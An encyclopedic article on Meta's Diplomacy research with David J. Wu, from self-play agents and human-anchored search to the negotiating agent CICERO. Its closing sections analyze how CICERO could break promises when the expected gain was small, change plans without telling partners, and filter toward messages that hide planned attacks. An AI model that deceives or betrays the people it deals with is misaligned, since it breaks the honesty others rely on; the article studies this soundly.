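# David J. Wu and Meta's Diplomacy research: from human-regularized search to CICERO

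## Diplomacy, the limits of self-play, and Wu's part in the project

David J. Wu is an American computer scientist best known as the author of KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. In 2021 and 2022 he worked at FAIR, the artificial-intelligence laboratory of Meta (Facebook until late 2021), on a team that built programs to play the board game Diplomacy with people. Programs had become very strong at Go by playing against themselves, but the team found that the same method produced a Diplomacy player that did badly with unfamiliar players. Much of the team's later work addressed this problem by having programs plan for a high score while penalizing play that strays from what humans do. This idea led first to a search method, piKL, then to an agent, Diplodocus, and then to CICERO, a program that also negotiated in English. CICERO's honesty was later disputed.

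### The game

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for a map of 75 regions. Thirty-four of these are supply centers, and a player who holds a majority of 18 wins outright. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units, which are armies or fleets. Players may build more units when they gain centers and must disband some when they lose them.

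On each movement turn, a player orders each unit to hold, move to a neighboring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All players reveal their orders at the same time. The side with more support prevails, and equal support usually ends in a standoff, so a lone unit cannot push another out of its region. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022), the paper on CICERO, this often leaves players unable to make progress alone. But a unit may support another player's unit, and most of the bargaining is about such support. The supporting order has to match the move exactly. For example, a French army in Picardy can support an English fleet's move from the North Sea into Belgium, but the support has no effect if England sends the fleet to Holland instead.

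In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate privately in pairs before each simultaneous move. They can promise anything, and the rules don't require them to keep their promises. In no-press Diplomacy, players can't send messages, so they can signal only through their moves.

Most games end without an outright winner, by agreement or on a fixed date. The FAIR team then used sum-of-squares scoring, in which a player with $C_i$ centers receives the share

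$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Suppose three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centers. The squares are 256, 100 and 64, which total 420, so the scores are about 61%, 24% and 15%. Under simple proportional scoring, the leader would get 47%. An outright win scores 100%. Seven equally good players will average one seventh each, or 14.3%, which is the baseline for every seven-player result below.

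Diplomacy also has too many possible actions for a program to list them all. An action is a full set of orders for one player's units. A player may command up to 17 units, and each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so the number of possible actions on a single turn often exceeds $10^{20}$ (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*).

### Why self-play works in Go and can fail among allies

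A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. One way to obtain a good policy is self-play, in which a program plays many games against copies of itself and shifts its policy towards the actions that its analysis of those games favors. Wu said in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that he named KataGo after kata, the martial-arts forms that a student practices without an opponent. To obtain an imitation policy, researchers instead train a neural network to predict what people did in recorded games and use its predictions as the policy.

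To compare two policies the team used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\tau$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)},$$

which is zero when the two are identical. Say that humans in some position choose one action 80% of the time and another 20%. A program that splits its choice evenly has a divergence of about 0.22 from them (with natural logarithms). A program that always plays the rarer action has a divergence of 1.61, and if humans chose that action only once in a hundred games the figure would be 4.61. The measure is lenient towards small shifts of emphasis and severe on actions that people almost never play.

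Go, chess and two-handed poker are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one side wins what the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite games of this kind, each side has a policy that guarantees it a certain expected score whatever the opponent does. In a balanced game, a player using such a policy does not lose on average. Well-designed self-play algorithms converge to such a policy, given enough computing power. A game may have several of these policies, but they all guarantee the same expected score, so it does not matter which one training reaches. It also does not matter whether the opponent plays like a human, because no opponent can push the expected score below the guarantee.

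Diplomacy scores also add up to a constant, but with seven players, two can gain together at the expense of a third, and to do so they have to coordinate. For example, two allies, A and B, might each have an army next to the same defended region. The attack succeeds if A attacks and B supports, or if B attacks and A supports. If both attack, they block each other, and if both support, neither army moves. Each of the two successful arrangements is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing policy alone. Two copies of one program can settle on the first arrangement and succeed every time, but the same program will fail every time with players who are used to the second. More self-play will not help, because the program's games against itself contain no information about what other players are used to.

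*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that programs that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, and so would be useless partners for an English speaker. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a four-way stop, where a self-driving car has to follow drivers' existing conventions rather than its own solution. In Diplomacy the conventions include holding grudges, and Noam Brown, one of the team's leaders, wrote in a public question session in December 2022 that approaches relying purely on self-play had been unable to anticipate "human" behaviors like retaliation.

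Self-play from scratch had been enough for superhuman play in six-player poker, which seems to contradict the argument. In the CICERO paper, Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate. If they are right, the need to coordinate is what limits self-play, and the number of players matters only because alliances require a game with more than two.

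### DORA: Diplomacy without human data

In the 2021 paper, Anton Bakhtin, Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown tested this by training an agent from scratch on no-press Diplomacy, without any human games. They named it DORA, for "Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration".

DORA has two neural networks. A value network estimates each player's expected score from a position, and a proposal network suggests actions worth considering. On every turn of a self-play game the program samples 250 actions per player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 likeliest. It then treats the turn as a small game of its own, in which the payoff of any combination of actions is the value network's estimate for the position that would result. An iterative procedure, regret matching, approximates a Nash equilibrium of this small game by repeatedly shifting probability towards the actions a player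 would have regretted not choosing. The agents mostly play that equilibrium, with an occasional random candidate for variety, and both networks learn from it. The proposal network learns to predict the equilibrium policy. The value of a position $s$ moves towards the value of what follows:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\,V(f(s,a))\Big).$$

Here $r$ is any reward received at $s$, $\sigma(a)$ is the equilibrium probability of the players' combined action $a$, $f(s,a)$ is the resulting position, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for future rewards.

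The weak point is the proposal network, since training can never reinforce an action the network never suggests. In one game against a human, an earlier version of the agent left an army in Tyrolia that it considered safe. Austria had more than four million valid actions, and exactly two would dislodge the army. Human players quickly spotted them, but random sampling would almost never find either. To find such actions, the "double oracle" step randomly changes the orders of neighboring units in actions that are already good, then adds the variant that does best against the current equilibrium. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, this step raised the trained agent from 927 to 1023, while wholly random variants raised it only to 956.

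Bakhtin and colleagues first tried DORA on a popular two-player variant, France against Austria, which keeps the huge number of actions but removes the alliances. Training took around a week on 192 graphics processors. Five strong human players, including the top-ranked player of the variant on the site webDiplomacy, then played 26 counted games against it, after as many practice games as they liked. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73% as France, a side that wins only about a third of games between evenly matched programs. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for the luck of its own random choices. That is superhuman play, but an opponent that the researchers trained solely to beat DORA won 90.5% of its games. KataGo has had similar weaknesses. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes how researchers found that it misjudged groups of stones that loop back on themselves.

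The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers placed one agent against six copies of another. Their main benchmark was SearchBot, an earlier FAIR agent that looks one turn ahead with networks trained on human games. They also trained a version of their own agent that started from human-trained networks and kept drawing its candidate actions from human play. This version appears in the table as "human-started agent".

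| Single agent | Six copies of | Score of the single agent (par 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

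SearchBot did far worse at a table of DORAs than DORA did at a table of SearchBots, which is the opposite of what we would expect if DORA were simply the weaker player. The two DORA runs are stronger evidence that the agents had incompatible habits. They shared a training method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each scored well below par against the other. A difference in strength cannot explain this, because one of the two would then have scored above par. Two runs are a small sample, and the authors say only that their results "suggest" different equilibria.

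These opponents were all programs. In 2022, DORA played 50 games in a tournament, each against six humans. Bakhtin and colleagues report in the Diplodocus paper that it averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. This result was below average, and much weaker than what the same method had achieved against the best humans in the two-player game.

The agent that started from human data did best by a wide margin against SearchBot, but its score fell as self-play moved it away from that starting point. After 50,000 training updates it scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, and after 300,000 it scored only 28.4%. When the researchers let the candidate actions change during training, the score had already fallen to 20.5% at 100,000 updates.

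### What Wu contributed

Wu had written game programs as a hobby for years before he worked on Diplomacy. As a Harvard student he started a program for Arimaa, a game played with an ordinary chess set and designed to be hard for computers. In 2015 the program beat three top human players, winning seven games and losing two, according to Harvard SEAS's *Alumni profile*. It relied on search techniques long used in computer chess. In the team's Reddit session of December 8, 2022, a comment signed "DW" under the shared account MetaAI_Official says that he had no practical experience of machine learning before 2017, when he chose an introductory project he thought would be fun, "human move prediction with deep neural nets in computer Go". He then built KataGo, modeled on DeepMind's self-play program AlphaZero. NetEase's interview *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身* (2020) describes him as an AI researcher at the trading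 firm Jane Street.

He had therefore worked on both halves of the Diplomacy problem, predicting human moves and learning by self-play, before he joined the project. The papers' contribution statements reflect this background fairly closely, though the DORA paper has none and lists Wu second of four authors. He shares first authorship of the piKL paper with Athul Paul Jacob and Gabriele Farina. Its statement credits him as the primary researcher for Monte Carlo tree search in chess and Go (the branch of the work that added look-ahead to human-trained networks) and as a contributor to the direction, experiments and writing of the whole paper. One of the paper's baselines is his own 2018 Go network, which predicted 55.3% of professional moves correctly. For the Diplomacy version of piKL, Jacob was the primary researcher, Farina had the main role in formulating the algorithm, and Brown initiated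 the project.

Wu is one of six equal first authors of the Diplodocus paper, where he contributed mainly to reinforcement learning and infrastructure. The paper's contribution statement credits Lerer, Jacob, Farina and Brown with DiL-piKL, the refinement of piKL that the agent depends on. The CICERO paper lists 26 authors alphabetically and marks Wu as one of 14 who contributed equally. Its contribution statement includes him among the 19 who developed the algorithms, code and experiments and the 15 who wrote the paper. It does not divide the work any further, so it gives no basis for crediting him, or any other single developer, with a particular component such as the dialogue model or the planner.

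## Search that stays close to human play: piKL and DiL-piKL

Wu's part of the piKL paper dealt with chess and Go. Programs that imitate people in these games predict human moves well, but they play worse than the people they copy. The leading example in chess was Maia, a family of neural networks that other researchers had trained on games from the site Lichess, with a separate network for each rating level. Maia1900 learned from about ten million games between players rated 1900 to 1999, yet Jacob and colleagues judge that it plays clearly below that level in all but the fastest games. Self-play programs play well but predict human moves less accurately. Versions of Wu's KataGo picked the human move only 35% to 43% of the time, while a network that the team trained on professional Go games did so 57.8% of the time.

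### Tree search with a human prior

The team's remedy in both games was Monte Carlo tree search, the look-ahead method that AlphaZero and KataGo use. It explores possible continuations one path at a time. At each position $s$ along a path, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average result so far of move $a$ in position $s$, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $\tau(s,a)$ is the probability a neural network gave it before the search (the "prior"), and $c$ is a constant set by the programmer. When a path reaches a new position, a value network estimates the outcome, and the search updates the averages along the path. In these experiments, the search stopped after 50 paths. The program's policy then gives each move a probability equal to its share of the visits.

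The second term is a bonus for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as visits accumulate. A move with a low prior therefore collects many visits only if its results are clearly better. Grill and colleagues showed in 2020 that the visit shares approximately maximize expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior, $\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$. The weight $\lambda$ rises with $c$ and falls as the search gets longer.

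In other words, ordinary tree search was already KL-regularized. AlphaZero takes its prior from self-play, so the penalty keeps it near its own habits. If the prior comes from human games, the same search stays near human play, and the prior becomes what the team called an anchor policy. The setting of $c$ matters a great deal. Earlier researchers had added tree search to a human-trained chess network with a standard engine's settings and found that it predicted people worse. Jacob and colleagues tried a different range:

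| Setting of $c$ | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: score against raw network | Go: human moves predicted | Go: score against raw network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

The chess columns are for Maia1900, and draws count as half a win. At $c = 2$, the search predicted human moves best in both games and scored more than 85% against the same network without search. The gains in prediction are about a percentage point or less, but the standard error is only about 0.1. With weaker anchoring, at $c = 0.5$, the program became even stronger but predicted human moves less accurately than the network alone.

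Searching for good moves probably helps a program predict people because people look for good moves too, and a network that chooses moves without search cannot fully reproduce their planning. The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Search added 0.2 points when predicting players rated around 1100, 0.5 at 1500 and 1.1 at 1900. For the 1900 group, the gain was 0.8 points in three-minute games and about 2.2 in the slowest games, although the last figure has a standard error of more than half a point. The team did not test the programs against human opponents, so the evidence on strength comes only from games between programs.

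### The piKL formula

Tree search of this kind works when players move in turn and can see everything. In Diplomacy they move simultaneously, so the team needed another search method with the same penalty. They built it on hedge, an iterative procedure similar to DORA's regret matching, and called the result piKL. Each player $i$ in the search maximizes

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

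where $u_i$ is the expected score, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies, $\tau_i$ is the anchor policy and $\lambda$ is the anchor strength. The two policies inside the KL term have swapped places compared with tree search. Jacob and colleagues chose this direction because it made the theory and the programming easier, and found that the exact form mattered little.

Suppose for a moment that the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action has a known expected score $Q(a)$. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This requires $Q(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$ to be the same for every action, and solving for $\pi$ gives

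$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}.$$

The policy starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the action's score.

If humans play one move with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the popular move is worth 0.20 and the rare one 0.30, the odds in favor of the popular move are $9\,e^{-0.1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 1$ the popular move keeps a probability of 0.89, so the search has barely changed the human policy. Its probability falls to 0.77 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and to 0.0004 at $\lambda = 0.01$. The two moves are equally likely at a $\lambda$ of about 0.046. The shift away from human play depends on the difference in value relative to $\lambda$, so the policy follows human habit when little is at stake and abandons the habitual move when it is a serious mistake.

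In a real game the other players' policies are not fixed, because each depends on everyone else's. Like DORA, piKL treats each turn as a small game of its own, here with up to 30 likely actions per player from the imitation policy. It then runs 512 rounds. In each round every player computes a policy from the average scores so far, draws an action from it, and updates the averages given what the others drew. The early rounds use a smoothed version of the formula,

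$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda}\right\},$$

in which $\kappa$ shrinks towards zero, leaving the simpler expression above. The agent's final policy is the average over all rounds.

The anchor helps players coordinate. In the earlier example, two allies can take a region if one attacks and the other supports. If people in A's position usually attack and people in B's usually support, both anchors favor those moves from the first round. Attacking then has the higher expected score for A, and supporting has the higher expected score for B, so the search settles on the human arrangement.

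Jacob and colleagues proved two guarantees. The first is that, for any number of players, the KL divergence between the average policy and the anchor is in the long run at most the maximum reward divided by $\lambda$. This bound is loose, because Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the bound is 10, and a policy that always played an action humans choose once in 20,000 games would satisfy it. The second guarantee applies only to two-player zero-sum games, where the average policies approximate a Nash equilibrium of the original game with an error that grows in proportion to $\lambda$. Neither theorem shows that the method plays seven-player Diplomacy well or in a human way, so the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

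### Results in no-press Diplomacy

The team measured how often each program predicted human players' orders in 226 held-out games, and how it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly improved on the imitation policy's accuracy.

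At $\lambda = 0.001$, the search traded some accuracy in predicting human orders for strength. It averaged 52.7% against the six imitators, while search without an anchor averaged about 46%, so a weak pull towards human play raised the score, at least against human-like opponents. The anchored search also predicted human orders better than the unanchored search, by around 6%. DORA predicted only 29.1% of them.

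The advantage was smaller when different kinds of agents played together. Jacob and colleagues filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some imitating humans and some searching for equilibria. piKL at $\lambda = 0.001$ averaged 32.9% and the best search without an anchor averaged 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points, so piKL's lead could be partly luck. Both were far ahead of the imitation policy, which averaged 7.9%, so most of the strength in this pool came from search, with or without an anchor.

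### DiL-piKL: different players, different anchor strengths

piKL uses a single $\lambda$ both to model how closely other players follow human habit and to set how closely the agent follows it. The two values should differ, since the best reply to human-like players is usually less human-like than their own play.

The Diplodocus paper by Bakhtin and colleagues separates the two with DiL-piKL ("distributional lambda piKL"), which replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a probability distribution. In each round of the search, every player draws a $\lambda$ and follows the policy for that value. The higher the value, the closer the player stays to the anchor rather than pursuing points. In play, the possible values were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely. When the search is over, the agent chooses its own orders with $\lambda = 0.0001$. Within the search, the other players still respond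 to the agent as if its $\lambda$ were drawn at random like theirs. On the first turn, the agent chooses its orders with $\lambda = 0.01$ instead, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

In the two-move example, suppose a stranger is equally likely to have a $\lambda$ of 1, 0.1 or 0.01. The agent then expects the stranger to choose the popular move about 55% of the time, although the agent itself would almost never choose it at $\lambda = 0.01$. With a single fixed $\lambda$, an action's probability falls exponentially as its expected value drops. Mixing several values of $\lambda$ keeps bad moves reasonably likely, because some types still make them.

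Different choices of $\lambda$ reproduce several simpler agents. If the agent's own $\lambda$ is extremely high, it imitates humans. If every player's $\lambda$ is zero, the search looks for an equilibrium without regard to human habits. If the other players' $\lambda$ is extremely high and the agent's is zero, the agent plays a best response to the imitation policy. The team also built this last version and named it BRBot. Because the imitation policy blunders more than people do, BRBot learns to rely on mistakes that real opponents often avoid.

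DiL-piKL has two theorems of its own. The first concerns regret, the amount by which a player's total payoff falls short of what the best single policy would have earned in hindsight. Whatever the other players do, each type's regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so its average regret per round tends to zero. The payoff here includes the penalty for leaving the anchor, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the game score alone. The second theorem covers only two-player zero-sum games. If both players use the method, their policies converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalized game, in which each type plays its best reply to the opponent's mix of types. For seven-player Diplomacy, there is no proof that the search converges to an equilibrium, or that any equilibrium it finds suits human partners.

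### Training Diplodocus

The method described so far improves play during a game using existing networks. For Diplodocus, the team also used it to train the networks. They replaced regret matching with DiL-piKL in DORA's self-play loop, left the loop otherwise almost unchanged, and kept the human anchor policy fixed throughout training. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low with the types 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1.

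Self-play with an anchor gives the value network better examples. A network that learns from human-like but careless play will undervalue positions that only accurate play can hold. Diplomacy has many of these, such as stalemate lines, which attackers cannot break if the defender orders every unit correctly. With the anchor, both sides still play recognizably like humans but blunder less. Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training while still predicting human moves well, whereas DORA and a version that only started from human-trained networks drifted away from human play.

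In a test against a pool of other programs, Diplodocus-Low averaged 29%, Diplodocus-High 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. Five of the eight baseline agents in that pool also used DiL-piKL, which probably favored agents that played similarly, so games against people were a better test.

### The tournament

The team recruited 62 people, from beginners to experts, through Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy, and ran 200 no-press games with them. Each of four agents played 50 games, always against six humans. All players were anonymous, and the humans knew that one of the seven was a program but not which one. The team paid them by the hour instead of by result to discourage collusion. Players had five minutes per turn, and from the game year 1909 each game could end at random.

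| Participant | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranking covers only participants with at least five games. The Elo rating here adjusts for the strength of the opposition and the advantages of some starting powers. Only two people had a higher average score than the Diplodocus agents. One had played two games and the other had played one.

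The margins in the table are single standard errors, and they are wide. The gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is no larger than the error on either score. Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not show whether Diplodocus beats the best humans, or even BRBot. They conclude that it plays at least at expert level in this group, which seems fair. The gap to DORA is much clearer. In roughly the first 80 games, the contractor mistakenly ended play too early, so finishes between 1909 and 1911 were more common than they should have been. The agents had trained for the intended schedule, and it is hard to say whom the error helped.

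Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. Each read seven games per agent, and no two experts read the same games. All three named a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which. Two preferred Diplodocus-Low, and one of them called its strength "exceptional". The third called the same agent "very weak" and preferred Diplodocus-High. One expert ranked BRBot above Diplodocus-High. The samples were small, so the experts may have disagreed because they read different games.

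The experts' comments on cooperation are more informative than their rankings. One wrote that DORA did not seem to "account for vindictiveness". The Diplodocus agents signaled alliances better, but this did not always help them. According to another expert, Diplodocus-High would keep proposing the same alliance to a player who had declined it. The first expert found that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn and so sometimes wasted the goodwill it had built up. Anchoring an agent to average human play makes its moves familiar, but does not by itself enable it to identify which of the six other players are willing to work with it.

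### Later uses

The method needs human games to learn from, which Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) name as its main limitation in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. They had extended piKL to the cooperative card game Hanabi, where it did better with human partners than a best response to a plain imitation policy. Driving research suggests that a small amount of human data can be enough. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars by self-play with a KL penalty towards an imitation policy, citing the Diplomacy work as a forerunner. With an imitation policy learned from 30 minutes of human driving, the cars caused collisions in 0.7% of test scenarios, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. The other cars in the test replayed recorded human trajectories and could not react,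 so the result does not show how the trained cars would perform among live drivers.

Other researchers have used piKL itself. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used it to simulate a person for training a Minecraft building assistant. After ten minutes, the piKL model had completed 75% of a house, compared with 80% for real people and 41% for a model that only imitated them. In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on action values from piKL and beat CICERO at no-press Diplomacy with, by their estimate, 1.5% of CICERO's training data.

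## CICERO: how it chose its moves and its words

In full-press Diplomacy, unlike the no-press version that Diplodocus played, players negotiate, so a program has to judge which agreements its partners will keep and write messages that fit its own plans. CICERO combined the anchored search from the no-press work with two neural networks. One read the conversations and gave the search an anchor policy, and the other wrote English messages based on the plan that the search produced.

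The team trained both on 125,261 games that people had played on webDiplomacy. Of these, 40,408 contained dialogue, with 12.9 million messages in all. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) outlines the system, and its *Supplementary Materials* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) give most of the detail.

### Predicting the other players

At the start of each turn, an imitation policy predicted the orders of all seven players from the board, the recent orders and all the messages CICERO had sent or received. These predictions served as the anchor policy $\tau$.

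Other players could easily have manipulated this policy if CICERO had followed it alone. In one test position, the policy gave England a 94% chance of convoying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had agreed to nothing, but the policy now gave an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the network had learned to link the message to the move whether or not there was an agreement. The search corrects for this because it also takes expected score into account, so a message alone cannot make a bad move attractive.

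CICERO kept up to 35 candidate actions per player and ran DiL-piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only the conversation it had shared with that player. Diplodocus had run the search for all seven players at once, but CICERO had to account for private conversations. If CICERO is playing Italy and privately discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France does not know about it and should not be expected to react. In the search with Austria, CICERO and Austria adjusted their policies to each other over 256 rounds, while a policy that ignored dialogue and needed less compute filled in orders for the other five.

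The possible values of $\lambda$ ran from 0.001 to 0.3, covering both players who do almost exactly what their messages suggest and players who take whatever gains the position offers. CICERO had no separate lie detector during play. If Austria promised support, the anchor policy gave support a higher probability, and the search then lowered that probability if Austria had much to gain from another move.

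The paper illustrates this with a position in which CICERO, as France, is fighting England and has just offered a truce. If England agrees and asks CICERO to pull back its fleet, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and CICERO withdraws too. If England replies that it can't trust France, CICERO predicts an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on the condition that France vacate Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would expose it too much.

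The team trained the value network for these searches by self-play without dialogue, since simulating conversations in every training game would have taken an enormous amount of computation. Instead, they anchored self-play to the joint orders of all seven players in human games. People who have talked often give orders that fit together, so the joint pattern reflects their conversations even without the text. Against six programs that coordinated in this way, an agent scored 55% with the new value network and 47% with one trained by Diplodocus's method.

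### The choice rule and the price of a broken promise

CICERO then combined its six separate predictions into a joint forecast $\pi_{-i}$ of what the others would do, giving more weight to combinations of orders that fit together. It chose the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003.$$

Here $u_i$ is CICERO's expected share of the final score, from 0 to 1. The rule has no term for keeping promises. A promise matters only because it changes the anchor policy $\tau$. People usually make the moves they have agreed to, so an agreed move becomes likely under $\tau$.

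The formula implies a price for breaking an agreement. Suppose CICERO has two options, one that keeps an agreement and one that breaks it, and that humans who had said the same things would keep it 99% of the time. CICERO breaks the agreement if

$$u(\text{break}) + 0.003 \log 0.01 > u(\text{keep}) + 0.003 \log 0.99,$$

which is the same as

$$u(\text{break}) - u(\text{keep}) > 0.003 \log 99 \approx 0.014.$$

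So a gain of about 1.4 percentage points of the final score is enough. For comparison, suppose six players hold five supply centers each and the seventh holds four. If a player with five captures one from another player with five and the game ends there, the capturing player's share under sum-of-squares scoring rises from 15.1% to 21.4%, a gain of more than four times the threshold.

The gain at which CICERO becomes as likely to break an agreement as to keep it also rises slowly as betrayal becomes rarer among humans. If humans would break the agreement one time in ten, that gain is about 0.007. If they would break it only one time in a thousand, it is about 0.021. CICERO assumed that many other players were more strongly tied to what they had said. For a player with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an agreement that humans would keep 99% of the time, the gain would have to be 0.46.

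These thresholds are derived from the formula, not measured in games. The supplement also says that, in the search, CICERO raised $\lambda$ in positions where the outcome was uncertain, lowered it where the outcome was clearer, and multiplied all values of $\lambda$ by ten on the first turn. If these adjustments also applied to the final choice, the threshold would have varied with the position and been roughly 0.14 on the first turn.

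The value network received the board and recent orders but no messages. Its estimate could therefore account for how players usually respond to an attack, but not for the extra anger of a player who had been promised peace.

### From a plan to a message

Before writing a message, CICERO formed an intent, a set of planned actions for itself and the player it was addressing. Its own part of the intent was the action it had just chosen. For the other player, it considered actions that it predicted the player was reasonably likely to take and that a human was reasonably likely to bring up at that point in the conversation, then picked the one that would help CICERO most. In an example from Meta AI (2022), CICERO plays France, and the intent is for England to support its move into Burgundy. The message might be "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?"

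A language model with 2.7 billion parameters generated CICERO's messages. The team trained it first on internet text and then on the webDiplomacy messages. It learned to predict each message from the conversation, the board, recent orders, the sender's rating and the intent. During play, the team always set the rating to the highest of five levels so that the model would imitate better players.

Training this way required an intent for every message, but the records contained only messages and orders. A player's later orders are an unreliable guide to what a message meant, because the player may have been lying or may have changed plans. The team therefore trained a separate model to infer the intent.

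The team trained this model on a "truthful" subset of the data. They used a dialogue model to estimate, for every turn, how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one, and removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. To label a message, they cut off the conversation right after it and added a line from each player saying "I've entered those orders." The model then predicted orders as if the two players had just agreed. On 194 messages that the team had labeled by hand, 97% of the predictions contained the right orders, compared with 93% without the restriction to truthful turns and 77% for the basic version of the model.

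The team left lies in the language model's own training data. If a player promised support and then attacked, the intent label was meant to show the support promised in the message. The language model thus learned to write messages that matched the intent it received, so the honesty of CICERO's messages depended mostly on which intents CICERO gave the model.

### The honesty rule and its gaps

CICERO conditioned each message on "the action that it intends to play for the current turn." Bakhtin and colleagues chose this to maximize honesty and make coordination easier. But CICERO could still change its plan after writing a message.

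CICERO recomputed its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. It might sincerely promise Germany support and then, after a message from England, find that attacking Germany was better. The promise still made support more likely under $\tau$, but a large enough gain from attacking would outweigh that effect. The rule did not require CICERO to tell Germany about the change.

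The speed of the games made this worse. To keep up, the team ran the conversation with each player on a separate machine, and a new message restarted writing only on the machine handling its sender. CICERO could therefore finish and send a message to Germany without considering what England had just said. It also reused stored intents when it sent several messages in a row without receiving any.

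CICERO's promises about later turns had a weaker basis than its promises about the current one. To save time, it planned only the current turn and took its intents for future turns from a model that imitated human players. If it offered to help Italy the following year, the offer reflected what a person in its place might plausibly propose, and CICERO had not worked out whether helping would be a good move by then.

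The language model also sometimes departed from its intent, so the team added a filter. It estimated how likely CICERO's planned action would seem before and after a message, and blocked the message if it made the action noticeably less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages from earlier games, the filter caught 13 of the 20 that contradicted the plan (65%), but it also blocked 24% of the others. With only 20 contradictory messages, the true catch rate could easily be 45% or 80%, and the team had set the filter's threshold using the same messages. The filter also checked only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so it offered little protection against false statements about later turns.

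Another filter removed messages that could lower CICERO's score, such as an honest message that gave away an attack. CICERO wrote eight candidate messages and estimated how each would change the recipient's orders. If the best and worst candidates differed enough in their effect on CICERO's expected score, it discarded the worst three and chose at random from the rest. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time. When Diplomacy experts compared kept and discarded messages and had a preference, they chose the kept one 62% of the time. The filter favored messages that concealed an attack over messages that revealed it, though it did not give the language model a false plan to write from.

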